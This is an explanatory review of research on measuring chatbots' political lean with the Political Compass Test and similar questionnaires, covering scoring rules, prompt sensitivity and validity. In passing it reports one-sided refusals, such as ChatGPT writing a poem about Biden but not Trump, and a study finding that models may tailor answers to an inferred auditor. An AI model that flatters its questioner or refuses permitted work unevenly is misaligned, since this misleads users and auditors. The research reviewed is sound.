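# Measuring and Steering the Political Orientation of Language Models

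## Chatbots, their training and the two-axis political map

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. A chatbot is a language model that a company has trained further to hold a conversation. Since early 2023, researchers have been giving chatbots the political questionnaires that people fill in online and plotting the answers on a map with an economic axis and a social one. They often use the Political Compass Test (PCT), which has been public since 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a scoring rule converts the answers into two coordinates between -10 and +10. Most chatbots score as left-libertarian, which means left on economics and permissive on social questions. Researchers disagree about how much a position on the map means when the respondent is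 a program.

### One proposition, several answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 PCT propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and listed the four options without telling the models to choose one. Neither of the two GPT-4 versions picked an option for any proposition. Replies that picked nothing nearly always contained a disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and most then gave arguments for both sides. The PCT has no option for such replies, so most researchers add a forced-choice instruction, which requires the model to pick one of the four. The GPT-3.5 models had given only one usable answer between them before this instruction was added, and gave usable answers to at least four in five propositions afterward.

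Forcing a chatbot to choose between two labels can hide a qualified position. *The politics of AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes a test from April 2023 in which ChatGPT could reply only "Support" or "Not support", depending on whether the facts supported a statement. One statement called the use of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, racially discriminatory. ChatGPT replied "Support" when running on GPT-3.5 and "Not support" when running on GPT-4. The GPT-4 version also replied "Not support" to the opposite statement. Asked to explain, it wrote that critics see cultural biases in the exam which could produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but that the exam does not intentionally discriminate. Brookings treats the two "Not support" replies as a contradiction, but they look less strange beside the explanation, which is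 a qualified position that neither label fits. A tester who had tried only one of the two statements would have recorded a firm opinion.

A model can also reverse its answer when it writes freely. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write blog posts, podcast remarks and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, the model agreed under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed under most wordings of the writing task. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement.

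GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer chatbots differ in how they respond to pressure to choose. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven of them in autumn 2025. Most chose after one or two reminders, but Google's Gemini kept declining. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined far more often than the version before it, and when it did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary.

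There is a decent reason to force human respondents to choose an answer. Pew Research Center's *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* explains that the either-or format helps show how a person's values on different subjects fit together. This assumes that the respondent has such values, which is in doubt for a language model. Fixed options still have practical merits. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models echo political framing, keeps a five-point agreement scale because its numbers are directly comparable. It also includes open-text questions because they are closer to how people use an assistant and do not invite the model to agree by reflex. *POW* (2025) drops the options and has 27 models write short essays on the PCT propositions, partly because essays draw fewer refusals.

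The multiple-choice format may also shape the answers by suggesting to the model who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models to describe who was probably asking the questions. Of 353 usable descriptions, 94% named a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and 91% gave the multiple-choice format as the clue. The models also predicted that this person would expect left-leaning answers. If that prediction affects their answers, a PCT score partly reflects what the models think the questioner expects.

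### How a chatbot is made

Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) lists libraries, websites, social media, news reports and transcripts of speech among the sources of training text, and puts the total for GPT-3.5 at 250 billion words. Brookings, citing OpenAI, reports that the training mix for the earlier GPT-3 was 60% web pages collected by automatic crawling, 22% curated web text, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each prediction. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

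Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write example conversations, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Raters then judge the model's own answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This rating stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the common version, a second model learns to predict the ratings and then grades the chatbot's answers, because people could not grade enough of them.

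The system prompt is another layer, and it requires no training. It is a block of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so the company can rewrite it in an afternoon.

Political content can enter at any of these points. Some of the training text takes sides. The raters have opinions too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that their bias was the one that worried him most. Companies also intervene on purpose. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version gave low birth rates instead. Brookings attributes Grok's general move to the right to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller,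 chosen dataset. But an overnight change to a single answer could just as well come from an edited instruction, and an outsider usually cannot tell which caused it.

The disclaimers in the PCT experiments are also deliberate. OpenAI said in February 2023 that the workers who fine-tune ChatGPT train it not to give opinions on controversial political questions, according to *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an August 2023 AI Snake Oil post by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Forced-choice instructions counteract that training, and some researchers defend them as a way to reveal a bias that the trained reticence hides. Röttger and colleagues object that a side the model takes only when forced is poor evidence about the model. Their objection is strong if the question is how a chatbot treats the public, but weaker if the question is what bias remains from pretraining.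 Even then, the resulting label depends on how the tester forces the choice.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If "agree" has a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%, the model will disagree in about four out of ten new conversations. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest one. When Brookings ran every question three times, Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, changed its answer between runs on 42.5% of the questions.

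Prompt wording can also change a model's answers, even without random sampling. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view".

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives a formula that keeps the two causes apart. Write $C$ for a coordinate on the map and $s$ for the wording of the prompt. Then

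$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

The left side is the total variance of the coordinate. The first term on the right is the variance that remains when the wording is fixed, averaged over wordings, and the last term is the variance of the average coordinate across wordings. If one wording always gives -3 and another always gives -5, the total variance is 1, and all of it comes from wording. If each wording instead gives -3 half the time and -5 the other half, the total variance is still 1, but all of it comes from chance. Averaging a hundred answers to the same wording greatly reduces the variance from chance but doesn't reduce the variance from wording. A tester who repeats a single prompt many times can therefore report a very steady coordinate even though another prompt would have given a different one.

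### Where the two axes come from

The political terms "left" and "right" come from the seating of the French assemblies after 1789, where supporters of the old order sat on the right. A single left-right line has never fully captured political views. In the 1950s the psychologist Hans Eysenck, working in Britain, took political statements from newspapers and tracts and asked people how far they agreed with each. He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain which answers tend to go together, and found two. *Personality and Attitudes Towards Current Political Topics* (Riemann, Grubich and colleagues, 1993) describes the first as running from radicalism to conservatism, which is the familiar left-right line, and the second as running from tough-mindedness to tender-mindedness. Communists and fascists were far apart on the first dimension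 but close together on the second, where both were tough-minded. The 1956 chart described in Columbia Political Review's *The Political Compass Test and the Death of Politics* has fascism at the upper right, communism at the upper left and liberalism at the bottom, between left and right.

Political attitudes don't always fall along two axes, however. When Riemann and colleagues asked 184 Germans about 162 issues of the day, they found a four-factor solution easiest to interpret, and those factors explained only 24% of the variation in the answers. One factor concerned raising taxes for environmental protection and the development of Eastern Europe, a dimension that seems specific to Germany just after reunification.

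David Nolan, an American libertarian activist, drew his chart in 1969 from a principle, without survey data. He held that political positions differ mainly in how much government control they favour, and he gave economic freedom one axis and personal freedom the other. He had in mind someone who wants unregulated markets and also legal drugs and prostitution. On a single left-right line, that person averages out as a moderate, although, as *Positive & Negative Liberties in Three Dimensions* points out, none of the beliefs is moderate. Nolan's chart puts that person in one corner and the traditional left and right in two others, diagonally opposite each other.

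The Political Compass, the website that hosts the PCT, rotated the map so that left and right, which it calls "essentially a measure of economics", run along the horizontal axis. The site gives the example of France's National Front, which is labelled "far right" although its economic policies have at times been to the left of the Socialists'. It argues that the party's extremism lies in its social attitudes, which therefore need a separate scale. It cites Singapore as an example of a free economy under an authoritarian government. The site names Hans Eysenck, Wilhelm Reich and Theodor Adorno among its influences.

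The economic axis is meant to separate people by how they want the economy run, from collective control on the left to free markets on the right. A typical item is "The freer the market, the freer the people". The social axis is meant to separate them by how much authority they would allow over personal life, from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top, with items such as "All authority should be questioned". If two people both want nationalised railways but only one wants to bring back the death penalty, they should differ only on the social axis. Left and libertarian positions have negative scores, so the left-libertarian quadrant is at the lower left.

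### Four things people call political bias

A lean is a tendency in a model's questionnaire answers toward one side of an axis. A PCT coordinate can directly show only a lean, but much of the public argument is about other things.

Slant is one-sidedness in a model's ordinary prose. Brookings found that in spring 2023 ChatGPT professed neutrality when asked "Is President Biden a good president?" and the same question about Donald Trump, but then mentioned notable accomplishments only for Biden. OpenAI has since built its own test for bias in written answers. According to a commentary at the National Education Policy Center, the most common faults included speaking as though the model had a personal opinion, covering only one side, and escalation.

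Unequal treatment concerns what a chatbot will do and for whom. In early 2023, users reported that ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but not one about Trump. Brookings confirmed this in mid-April, and by early May ChatGPT was writing both. No questionnaire would have caught the problem, because questionnaires measure a chatbot's opinions and the fault was in its refusal.

Some factual errors favour a political side, or seem to. Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of Nazis, which Brookings suggests may have happened because its developers overcorrected for racial bias in training. Conservatives took the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda. Historical records can show whether such a picture is inaccurate, but not whether it is partisan. There is no comparable record for political slant, because someone first has to define what a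 balanced answer would look like.

A chatbot's test score can differ from the political lean of its sources or its writing. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets in Brookings' test, all of them conservative, but still scored left of centre and libertarian on the PCT. A chatbot that declines every test item has no measurable lean on the test but may still write slanted summaries. AI Snake Oil argues that behaviour in regular use matters most, since that is where a chatbot could nudge people's views, and that studying it requires usage data that the companies do not publish.

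### How the question became public

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By January 2023 researchers in Munich and Hamburg had posted a paper that found in it a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". In August a paper in the journal *Public Choice* drew coverage in the Washington Post and Forbes with a similar finding, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that its forced-choice prompt was far from real use. They put the same 62 propositions to ChatGPT as plain questions, and the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 of them. With multiple-choice options it answered about 80% directly. (Röttger and colleagues, using other instructions a few months later, could hardly get a label out of GPT-4 at all.)

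Governments were slower to act. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which calls for federal agencies to buy models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Brookings tested seven chatbots a few months later and found that the mainstream products were still left of centre when they answered, except for Grok. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. In July 2026 the unmodified GPT model used as the baseline in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) was still well inside the left-libertarian quadrant.

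## How answers become a point on the map

The Political Compass does not publish its scoring rule, so outsiders have to work it out from the coordinates the site returns. Researchers have now done this precisely enough to score a model without visiting the site. They can also calculate where the site would place answers that no sincere person would give, and some of those results are odd.

### Recovering the rule

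For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the researchers filled in 372 complete answer sheets at random, submitted each one to the public site and recorded the resulting coordinates. They then fitted a linear model, which assumes that each answer to each proposition is worth a fixed number of points and that a coordinate is the sum of those points. They fitted it on 322 of the sheets and used it to predict the other 50, with a typical error of about 0.003 points. If the site gave extra points for certain combinations of answers, the model would have predicted those 50 sheets poorly, so the scoring rule is, for all practical purposes, a sum.

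The data determine only the differences between the weights of options within the same proposition. Every sheet contains exactly one answer to each proposition, so adding a point to all four options of one proposition and subtracting a point from all four options of another leaves every total unchanged. The differences are enough for scoring, but two correct reconstructions can list different weights.

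In this reconstruction, 18 propositions count toward the economic axis, 43 count toward the social axis, and none counts toward both. The remaining proposition, which says that a truly free market needs limits on multinationals that could form monopolies, affects neither axis. The researchers checked it by hand on the site, and the coordinates stayed the same whichever option they chose. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, report 17 economic and 45 social propositions, using a scoring program that others had reverse-engineered. The two counts differ on only two propositions, the monopoly one and another that the newer reconstruction treats as economic. The older count treats both as social. The check by hand favours the newer count. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation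 of Large Language Models*, also use the split of 18, 43 and one.

The site sometimes scores propositions in ways a reader would not expect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* coded all 62 propositions by hand and found six with no clear political direction, including "Astrology accurately explains many things" and "Some people are naturally unlucky". The site scores both on the social axis, and moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement with either one shifts a respondent almost half a point toward the authoritarian end. The paper's coders judged the monopoly proposition, which the site does not score, to be an ordinary left-wing statement about the economy.

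### The formula, with one proposition worked through

Levy Yeyati and colleagues write the coordinate out as a weighted sum. In slightly simpler notation, for either axis,

$$C = b + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{q} w_q(a_q)$$

Here $a_q$ is the answer to proposition $q$, and $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points for that answer. The divisor $d$ scales the total to fit the map, and the constant $b$ shifts it. For the economic axis, $d$ is 8 and $b$ is 0.38. For the social axis, $d$ is 19.5 and $b$ is 2.41.

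The weights in use come from an early study of ChatGPT. They give the proposition "The freer the market, the freer the people" -8 points for "strongly disagree", -6 for "disagree", 0 for "agree" and +2 for "strongly agree". Divided by 8, these become -1, -0.75, 0 and +0.25. A respondent who switches from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" therefore moves 1.25 points to the right. Crossing between "disagree" and "agree" accounts for 0.75 of that, and "strongly" adds only 0.25 on either side, so the score depends more on which position a respondent takes than on how strongly they hold it.

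It may look strange that "agree" is worth nothing, but in these weights it is worth nothing on every proposition. This gives the two constants a plain meaning: (0.38, 2.41) is the position of someone who answers "agree" 62 times. It also creates a trap for anyone who scores a model that declines some items. If the scoring program simply leaves a missing answer out of the sum, it treats the refusal as "agree", and a model that refused everything would come out as moderately authoritarian. (Levy Yeyati and colleagues had only nine unusable answers out of 3,720, too few to matter.)

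The distance between the extreme options varies by proposition. It averages 1.11 points for economic propositions, with a range of 0.75 to 1.38, and 0.47 points for social ones, with a range of 0.36 to 0.57. The site has fewer economic propositions, but each counts more than twice as much on average, so the distances for each type add up to about 20 points, the full width of the map.

Two models that sit one point apart on the economic axis may disagree about only one proposition. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared models' answers in Spanish and English, five propositions accounted for 57% of all movement on the economic axis, compared with 38% for the top five on the social axis.

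Some studies ignore the site's weights. *Political Bias Audits* scores each answer as 2, 1, -1 or -2, flips the sign where agreement is left-wing, and averages the scores over the whole questionnaire, which gives a result between -2 and +2. On this scale, -1.2 is a strong lean to the left, although it would be close to the centre on the Political Compass.

### A model that always gives the same answer

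Suppose a model picks "strongly disagree" every time, whatever the proposition. On the economic axis, disagreement counts as left-wing for nine propositions and right-wing for the other nine, and the two groups cancel almost exactly. The social axis has no such balance. Disagreement counts as authoritarian for 12 propositions, such as "All authority should be questioned", and as libertarian for 31, such as "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes". The points for the 43 social answers add up to -132, and

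$$2.41 + \frac{-132}{19.5} \approx -4.36$$

The model lands at about (0, -4.36), well into libertarian territory, without having responded to a single idea. The published weights give these positions for the four possible habits:

| Answer to every proposition | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.0 | -4.36 |
| Disagree | -0.2 | -2.41 |
| Agree | +0.4 | +2.41 |
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | +4.36 |

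*Navigating the digital spectrum* reverses the signs and puts the constant "strongly disagree" model at (0, +4.36), an authoritarian reading. That cannot be right, because most of the social propositions are authoritarian statements, so a respondent who rejects them all must move down the map, toward the libertarian end. The error doesn't affect the study's own argument that a fixed habit can look like a political position. But it matters for other studies' results, because most chatbots score as libertarian and a habit of disagreeing would push them in that direction.

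Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models chose the two "disagree" options slightly more often than the two "agree" options. This is weak evidence of a habit of disagreeing, because real engagement with the propositions would also produce frequent disagreement. A sincere left-libertarian would disagree with 40 of the 61 propositions that count, 31 of them social and nine economic.

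*Political Bias Audits* reports the opposite tendency, toward agreement, which survey researchers know well from human respondents. By its hand coding, agreement is right-wing for 36 propositions and left-wing for only 20, so a respondent who agreed with everything would score about 0.26 to the right on the study's own short scale. The study concludes that its six models' left-wing scores are all the more convincing, because a tendency to agree would have pushed them to the right. This inference is sound for a model that tends to agree, but a tendency to disagree would push scores to the left and make a left-wing score less convincing.

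### Reading probabilities instead of answers

A score built from single answers inherits the luck of the draw. *Navigating the digital spectrum* avoids the draw. Its prompts label the four options with keys, such as A to D, and stop at the point where the model would write one. The researchers run the model for one step, read the numerical score it gives to each of the four keys, and convert the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They then weight the points for each option by its probability:

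$$C = b + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{q}\sum_{a} p_q(a)\,w_q(a)$$

Suppose that for the free-market proposition a model gives "strongly disagree" a probability of 0.1, "disagree" 0.5, "agree" 0.3 and "strongly agree" 0.1. The contribution to the economic coordinate is then (-0.8 - 3.0 + 0 + 0.2)/8, or -0.45. Recording only the most likely answer would give -0.75, while sampling a single answer would give 0 in three conversations out of ten. Because the score is a weighted sum of the probabilities, the researchers can pool hundreds of differently worded prompts by averaging either the probabilities or the scores, with the same result.

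The method needs the model's internal scores, which are easy to get from models that anyone can download. The study used eight such models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For models available only through a company's interface, researchers usually repeat the questions instead. Levy Yeyati and colleagues put every proposition to GPT-5.2 and four other models four times and averaged the points, which gives a much rougher estimate of the same quantity.

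Reading probabilities still forces a choice, because the calculation keeps only the four keys and discards everything else the model might have written. If a model would almost certainly have begun with a disclaimer, and the four keys together had a probability of 2%, the conversion still scales them up to 100%. The resulting coordinate describes which key the model would choose if it had to, but omits how unlikely it was to choose one.

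### Cancelling habits of format

Language models often favour a particular position in a list, or a particular letter, whatever option appears there. The usual layout puts "strongly disagree" at the top, beside the letter A, so either bias produces the constant answer described above. To deal with this, *Navigating the digital spectrum* presents the options in four arrangements, reversing the order of the labels, the letters, both or neither, and averages the results.

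| Arrangement | Option at the top of the list | Option with key A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Labels reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Keys reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the top option, or always answers A, gives "strongly disagree" in two arrangements and "strongly agree" in the other two. Its social coordinate is the average of -4.36 and +4.36, which is zero, and its economic coordinate is near zero in every arrangement. A model that picks each of the four options with equal probability also averages (0, 0), even without rearranging the options, because the constants 0.38 and 2.41 almost exactly offset the average of the weights.

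After this averaging, a coordinate far from the centre is hard to attribute to layout. But the procedure cancels only habits tied to a position or a letter. If a model picks the word "agree" wherever it appears, all four arrangements record "agree", and the model stays at +2.41 on the social axis. To detect that habit, a tester has to change the propositions themselves, for instance by also asking about the opposite statement, as Brookings did with the SAT.

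### How far chance can move the point

Sheets of uniformly random answers average (0, 0), but a single sheet rarely lands there. Under the reconstructed weights, the standard deviation for random sheets is about 2.0 points on the economic axis (variance 3.91) and 1.2 on the social axis (variance 1.54). Roughly one random sheet in three will land more than two points from the centre on the economic axis, a distance that a newspaper could easily report as a lean.

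The economic axis is noisier, even though its propositions carry as much total weight, because that weight is spread over fewer of them. When answers are independent, their variances add, and each answer's variance grows with the square of the distance it can move the point. The total variance is proportional to 18 × 1.11², or about 22, on the economic axis and 43 × 0.47², or about 9.5, on the other. The ratio between them is about 2.3, close to the 2.5 calculated from the exact weights.

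A real model does not guess uniformly, and its coordinate also depends on the prompt. The formula given earlier divides the total variance into a part that remains when the prompt is fixed and a part that comes from changing the prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calls these response entropy and prompt sensitivity, and it divides the second part further:

$$\text{Var}[C] \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big]}_{\text{answer uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

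Each $s$ is one complete way of giving the test, with a particular language, introduction, instruction, order of options and style of answer key. The term $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance due to factor $k$, such as language, and $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$ is the variance left after accounting for every factor. The first term comes directly from the probabilities, without repeated sampling. Estimating the other terms required many versions of the test. More than 134,000 combinations were possible, so the researchers drew 300 for each condition by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes every setting of a factor come up about equally often. For example, each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times.

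The economic axis had more answer uncertainty than the other axis, as expected from its heavily weighted propositions, but less unexplained sensitivity to the prompt. These differences roughly offset each other, so the total variance was similar on both axes.

The split between answer uncertainty and prompt sensitivity also depends on the temperature setting. Many testers set the temperature to zero so that the model gives the same answer every time, but this makes the score more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model is at 55% "disagree" and 45% "agree" on the free-market proposition, and a small change of wording reverses the two figures. If the answers are scored by probabilities, the model's economic coordinate moves by 0.075. At temperature zero, the recorded answer flips from "disagree" to "agree" and the coordinate moves by 0.75. Across the four largest models in the study, lowering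 the temperature left the total variance about the same but moved it from answer uncertainty into prompt sensitivity.

### Different answers, same point

Different sets of answers can produce the same precise coordinate. Consider five economic propositions with the same spacing as the free-market one. Measured from the middle of each proposition's range, a strong answer moves the point 0.625 to one side and a mild answer moves it 0.375. If one model gives five mild left-wing answers, its total is 5 × -0.375 = -1.875. If another gives four strong left-wing answers and one strong right-wing answer, its total is 4 × -0.625 + 0.625, which is also -1.875. The two models have the same position on the map, although the first is moderate and consistent while the second is emphatic and contradicts itself once.

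The full test allows the same ambiguity. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in English, it scored about (-5.7, -6.1). Under the published weights, a respondent who took the left-libertarian side of every proposition that counts, but never chose "strongly", would score about (-6.0, -5.5). A respondent who always answered "strongly", but took the opposite side on propositions carrying about a fifth of the weight, would score near (-6, -6). The coordinate does not show which of these respondents GPT-5.2 resembles more.

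*Navigating the digital spectrum* uses two measures to separate such cases. Extremeness is the share of propositions on which the model's most likely answer is one of the two "strongly" options. Directional agreement is the share on which that answer moves the point toward a chosen target, such as the left end of the economic axis. In the small example, the moderate model has an extremeness of 0 and a directional agreement of 1, while the emphatic model has an extremeness of 1 and a directional agreement of 0.8.

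Both measures use only the model's most likely answer, so a 51 to 49 split counts as much as certainty. The researchers accepted this because the most likely answer doesn't change with temperature and hardly changes when they compress a model to run on smaller hardware. Random answering gives 0.5 on both measures, since two of the four options are strong and two lie on each side. The social axis needs a correction because disagreeing is the libertarian answer to 31 of its 43 propositions, so a model that always disagrees would get a directional agreement of 0.72. The researchers therefore calculate directional agreement separately for those 31 and the other 12, then average the two results. That model then gets 1 on one group and 0 on the other, which averages to 0.5.

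The smallest model tested, a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, shows why the pair is useful. With no political instruction, its most likely answer was a "strongly" option on nearly four in five propositions, but its directional agreement with the left-libertarian side was 0.50 on both axes. Its strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out, so its coordinate lies near the centre of the map and makes the model look moderate. The largest Gemma 3 model chose "strongly" less often, on about three in five propositions, but its directional agreement was about 0.7 on both axes, and its coordinate is in the left-libertarian quadrant.

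## What the axes and the centre stand for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure, such as a preference for free markets. A test can produce precise coordinates and still lack it. Researchers usually assess it by checking whether scores on the test agree more with scores on other tests of the same trait than with scores on tests of different traits. For the PCT, the questions are whether the horizontal axis tracks economic outlook, whether the vertical axis tracks attitudes to authority, and whether (0, 0) matches anything people would recognise as the political centre.

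The makers have published little that would settle what the axes and the centre stand for. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Only a Little to the Left* that there is hardly any documentation of how the makers developed the propositions, or how and on whom they pretested them. Other researchers have had to check the axes independently.

### The PCT beside two other questionnaires

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the PCT and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. SapplyValues has 46 statements and three scales: economic, authority against liberty, and progressive against conservative. 8Values has 70 statements and four scales: economic, diplomatic, civil (state power against personal liberty) and societal (progress against tradition). Both score authority separately from cultural values,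 while the PCT has a single social axis. Each model took each questionnaire ten times, always in a new conversation, and the researchers submitted the answers to the questionnaires' own scoring pages. Another seven models took each questionnaire ten times, with the instruction worded differently each time.

In the paper's detailed results, 25 of the 26 models (96.154%) fall in the left-libertarian quadrant. The abstract gives 96.3%, which no count out of 26 can produce. The exception is Cohere's Command R, which scored slightly authoritarian. Of the seven extra models, only Grok 4.1 Fast fell outside the quadrant, on the economic right, which brings the total to 31 of 33.

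The PCT's economic axis measures something that the economic axes of 8Values and SapplyValues also measure, but the agreement is looser than the reported correlations suggest. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations of 0.92 with 8Values and 0.91 with SapplyValues. These figures come from the seven models tested with varied wording. One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored +3.0 on the PCT, while the others scored between -2.5 and -6.3, and a single distant point can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The averages published for the other 26 models give correlations of only about 0.7 with 8Values and 0.5 with SapplyValues, once all the scales run in the same direction.

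The social axis is harder to interpret. Across the 26 models, the PCT social score correlated at -0.64 with SapplyValues' progressive scale, so models with more progressive answers tended to score as more libertarian. Its correlation with SapplyValues' authority scale was only 0.05. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority. The propositions make this plausible. For example, someone who agrees that sex outside marriage is usually immoral moves toward the authoritarian end of the axis, even if they would not want a law against it.

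The 8Values results point to a different conclusion. The published averages for the 26 models give a correlation of about -0.8 between the PCT social score and 8Values' liberty scale, which is stronger than the correlation with progressive values. The authority scales in 8Values and SapplyValues also don't agree with each other, with a correlation of -0.19 in the runs with varied wording. SapplyValues' authority scale may work badly on language models. Apart from Grok 4, all 26 models scored within 2.6 points of one another on it, and random variation between runs can easily hide differences that small. The evidence therefore suggests that the PCT's social axis mixes cultural conservatism with authoritarianism, but it doesn't show that the axis leaves authoritarianism out. A model that scores -5 may reject state power, traditional morality or both.

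### Whether a program has the trait at all

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the PCT and 8Values measure political bias in models. On both tests, models' scores moved with the phrasing of the prompt and with further training, and training on politically neutral text moved them about as much as training on political text. The paper argues that people, by contrast, don't change their political answers because someone reframes the question or shows them mathematical formulae.

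The comparison with people overstates how stable people's answers are. Pew Research Center's *Small changes in survey scales can matter when measuring political ideology* reports a European experiment in which respondents placed themselves on both a five-point and a seven-point scale. More of them came out right of centre on the seven-point scale, and more came out left of centre on the five-point one. Reading a page of formulae is also a poor parallel for fine-tuning, which changes the internal numbers that produce every answer. Even so, the finding about neutral text means that a model's move two points to the right after training does not by itself show that the training text was right-wing.

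### The meaning of (0, 0)

The centre of the map is where random answers land on average. Nothing in the reconstructed scoring rule suggests that the makers surveyed a population and adjusted the scoring to put its average respondent there, so the centre may not match the average position of any electorate.

The Political Compass deliberately keeps its scale fixed. Its makers reject calls to "blow with prevailing political winds" and narrow the range, and they describe the test as applicable to all democracies. An early version of the site put Hitler's economic policies to the left of some of today's Labour parties. This approach is coherent because if most parties in a country move toward free markets over thirty years, a fixed scale shows the movement, while a scale that follows the average voter would hide it. The drawback is that "left of centre" means left of a point the makers chose,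 which may be some distance from the voters of any particular country.

The centre falls in a different place on other questionnaires. Grok 4 scored -0.4 on the PCT's economic axis, just left of centre, but came out on the free-market side on both SapplyValues and 8Values. On the authority axis, 25 of the 26 models were libertarian on the PCT, but 21 of the 26 were on the authoritarian side of zero on SapplyValues, mostly by a point or two. Whether a chatbot is called libertarian may therefore depend on which questionnaire the tester used.

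A fixed set of questions may also not match the issues that divide people in a given country. One PCT proposition is that no broadcaster, however independent, should receive public funding. In Britain, both Labour and Conservative governments have kept the licence fee that funds the BBC, so disagreeing is weak evidence of which party someone supports. In the United States, Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion from public broadcasting in July 2025 with no Democratic votes, so disagreeing puts a respondent on one side of a party dispute. If a model disagrees, the PCT shifts its coordinate by the same amount whether its user is in Britain or the United States.

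Time has a similar effect. Another proposition is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence. Since 2001 many American states have legalised the drug, and public support for doing so has grown. A model that matched average American opinion on this question would be more likely to agree now than in 2001, and would score as more libertarian, even though it matched the public equally well in both years. A tester would need to know how a representative sample of a country's voters scores on the same questions before claiming that a model is to their left.

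### A survey with a documented history

Faulborn and colleagues replaced the PCT with political statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades to compare attitudes across countries. They also ran the PCT's propositions through the same procedure so that the two sets could be compared, for a total of 89 statements.

Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. GPT-4 then wrote two more versions of each, a paraphrase and one with the opposite political meaning. The researchers combined the three versions with ten ways of asking, from "Give your opinion on the provided statement" to no introduction, and put each combination to 11 models three times. That produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text. The researchers trained a smaller model on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and used it to sort the answers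 into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. They discarded about a third of the data because the smaller model's confidence in its classifications was too low.

For the left-wing statements, the score $B_{\text{left}}$ is the share of usable answers that agree minus the share that disagree. $B_{\text{right}}$ is the same for the right-wing statements. The overall measure is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

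and runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements, disagrees with 20% and is neutral on the rest. Then $B_{\text{left}}$ is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, $B_{\text{right}}$ is -0.3, and its bias is -0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides, and the two cancel to zero. The reversed statements also cancel a habit of agreeing, even if the original set has more statements from one side. But a model that answers every statement neutrally also scores zero, so the measure cannot distinguish balance from self-contradiction.

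No model came out clearly on the right. The most left-wing models scored around the middle of the left-hand range, and GPT-4 scored close to zero. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the PCT propositions than on the World Values Survey ones, and some smaller models also showed a larger apparent cultural bias on the PCT.

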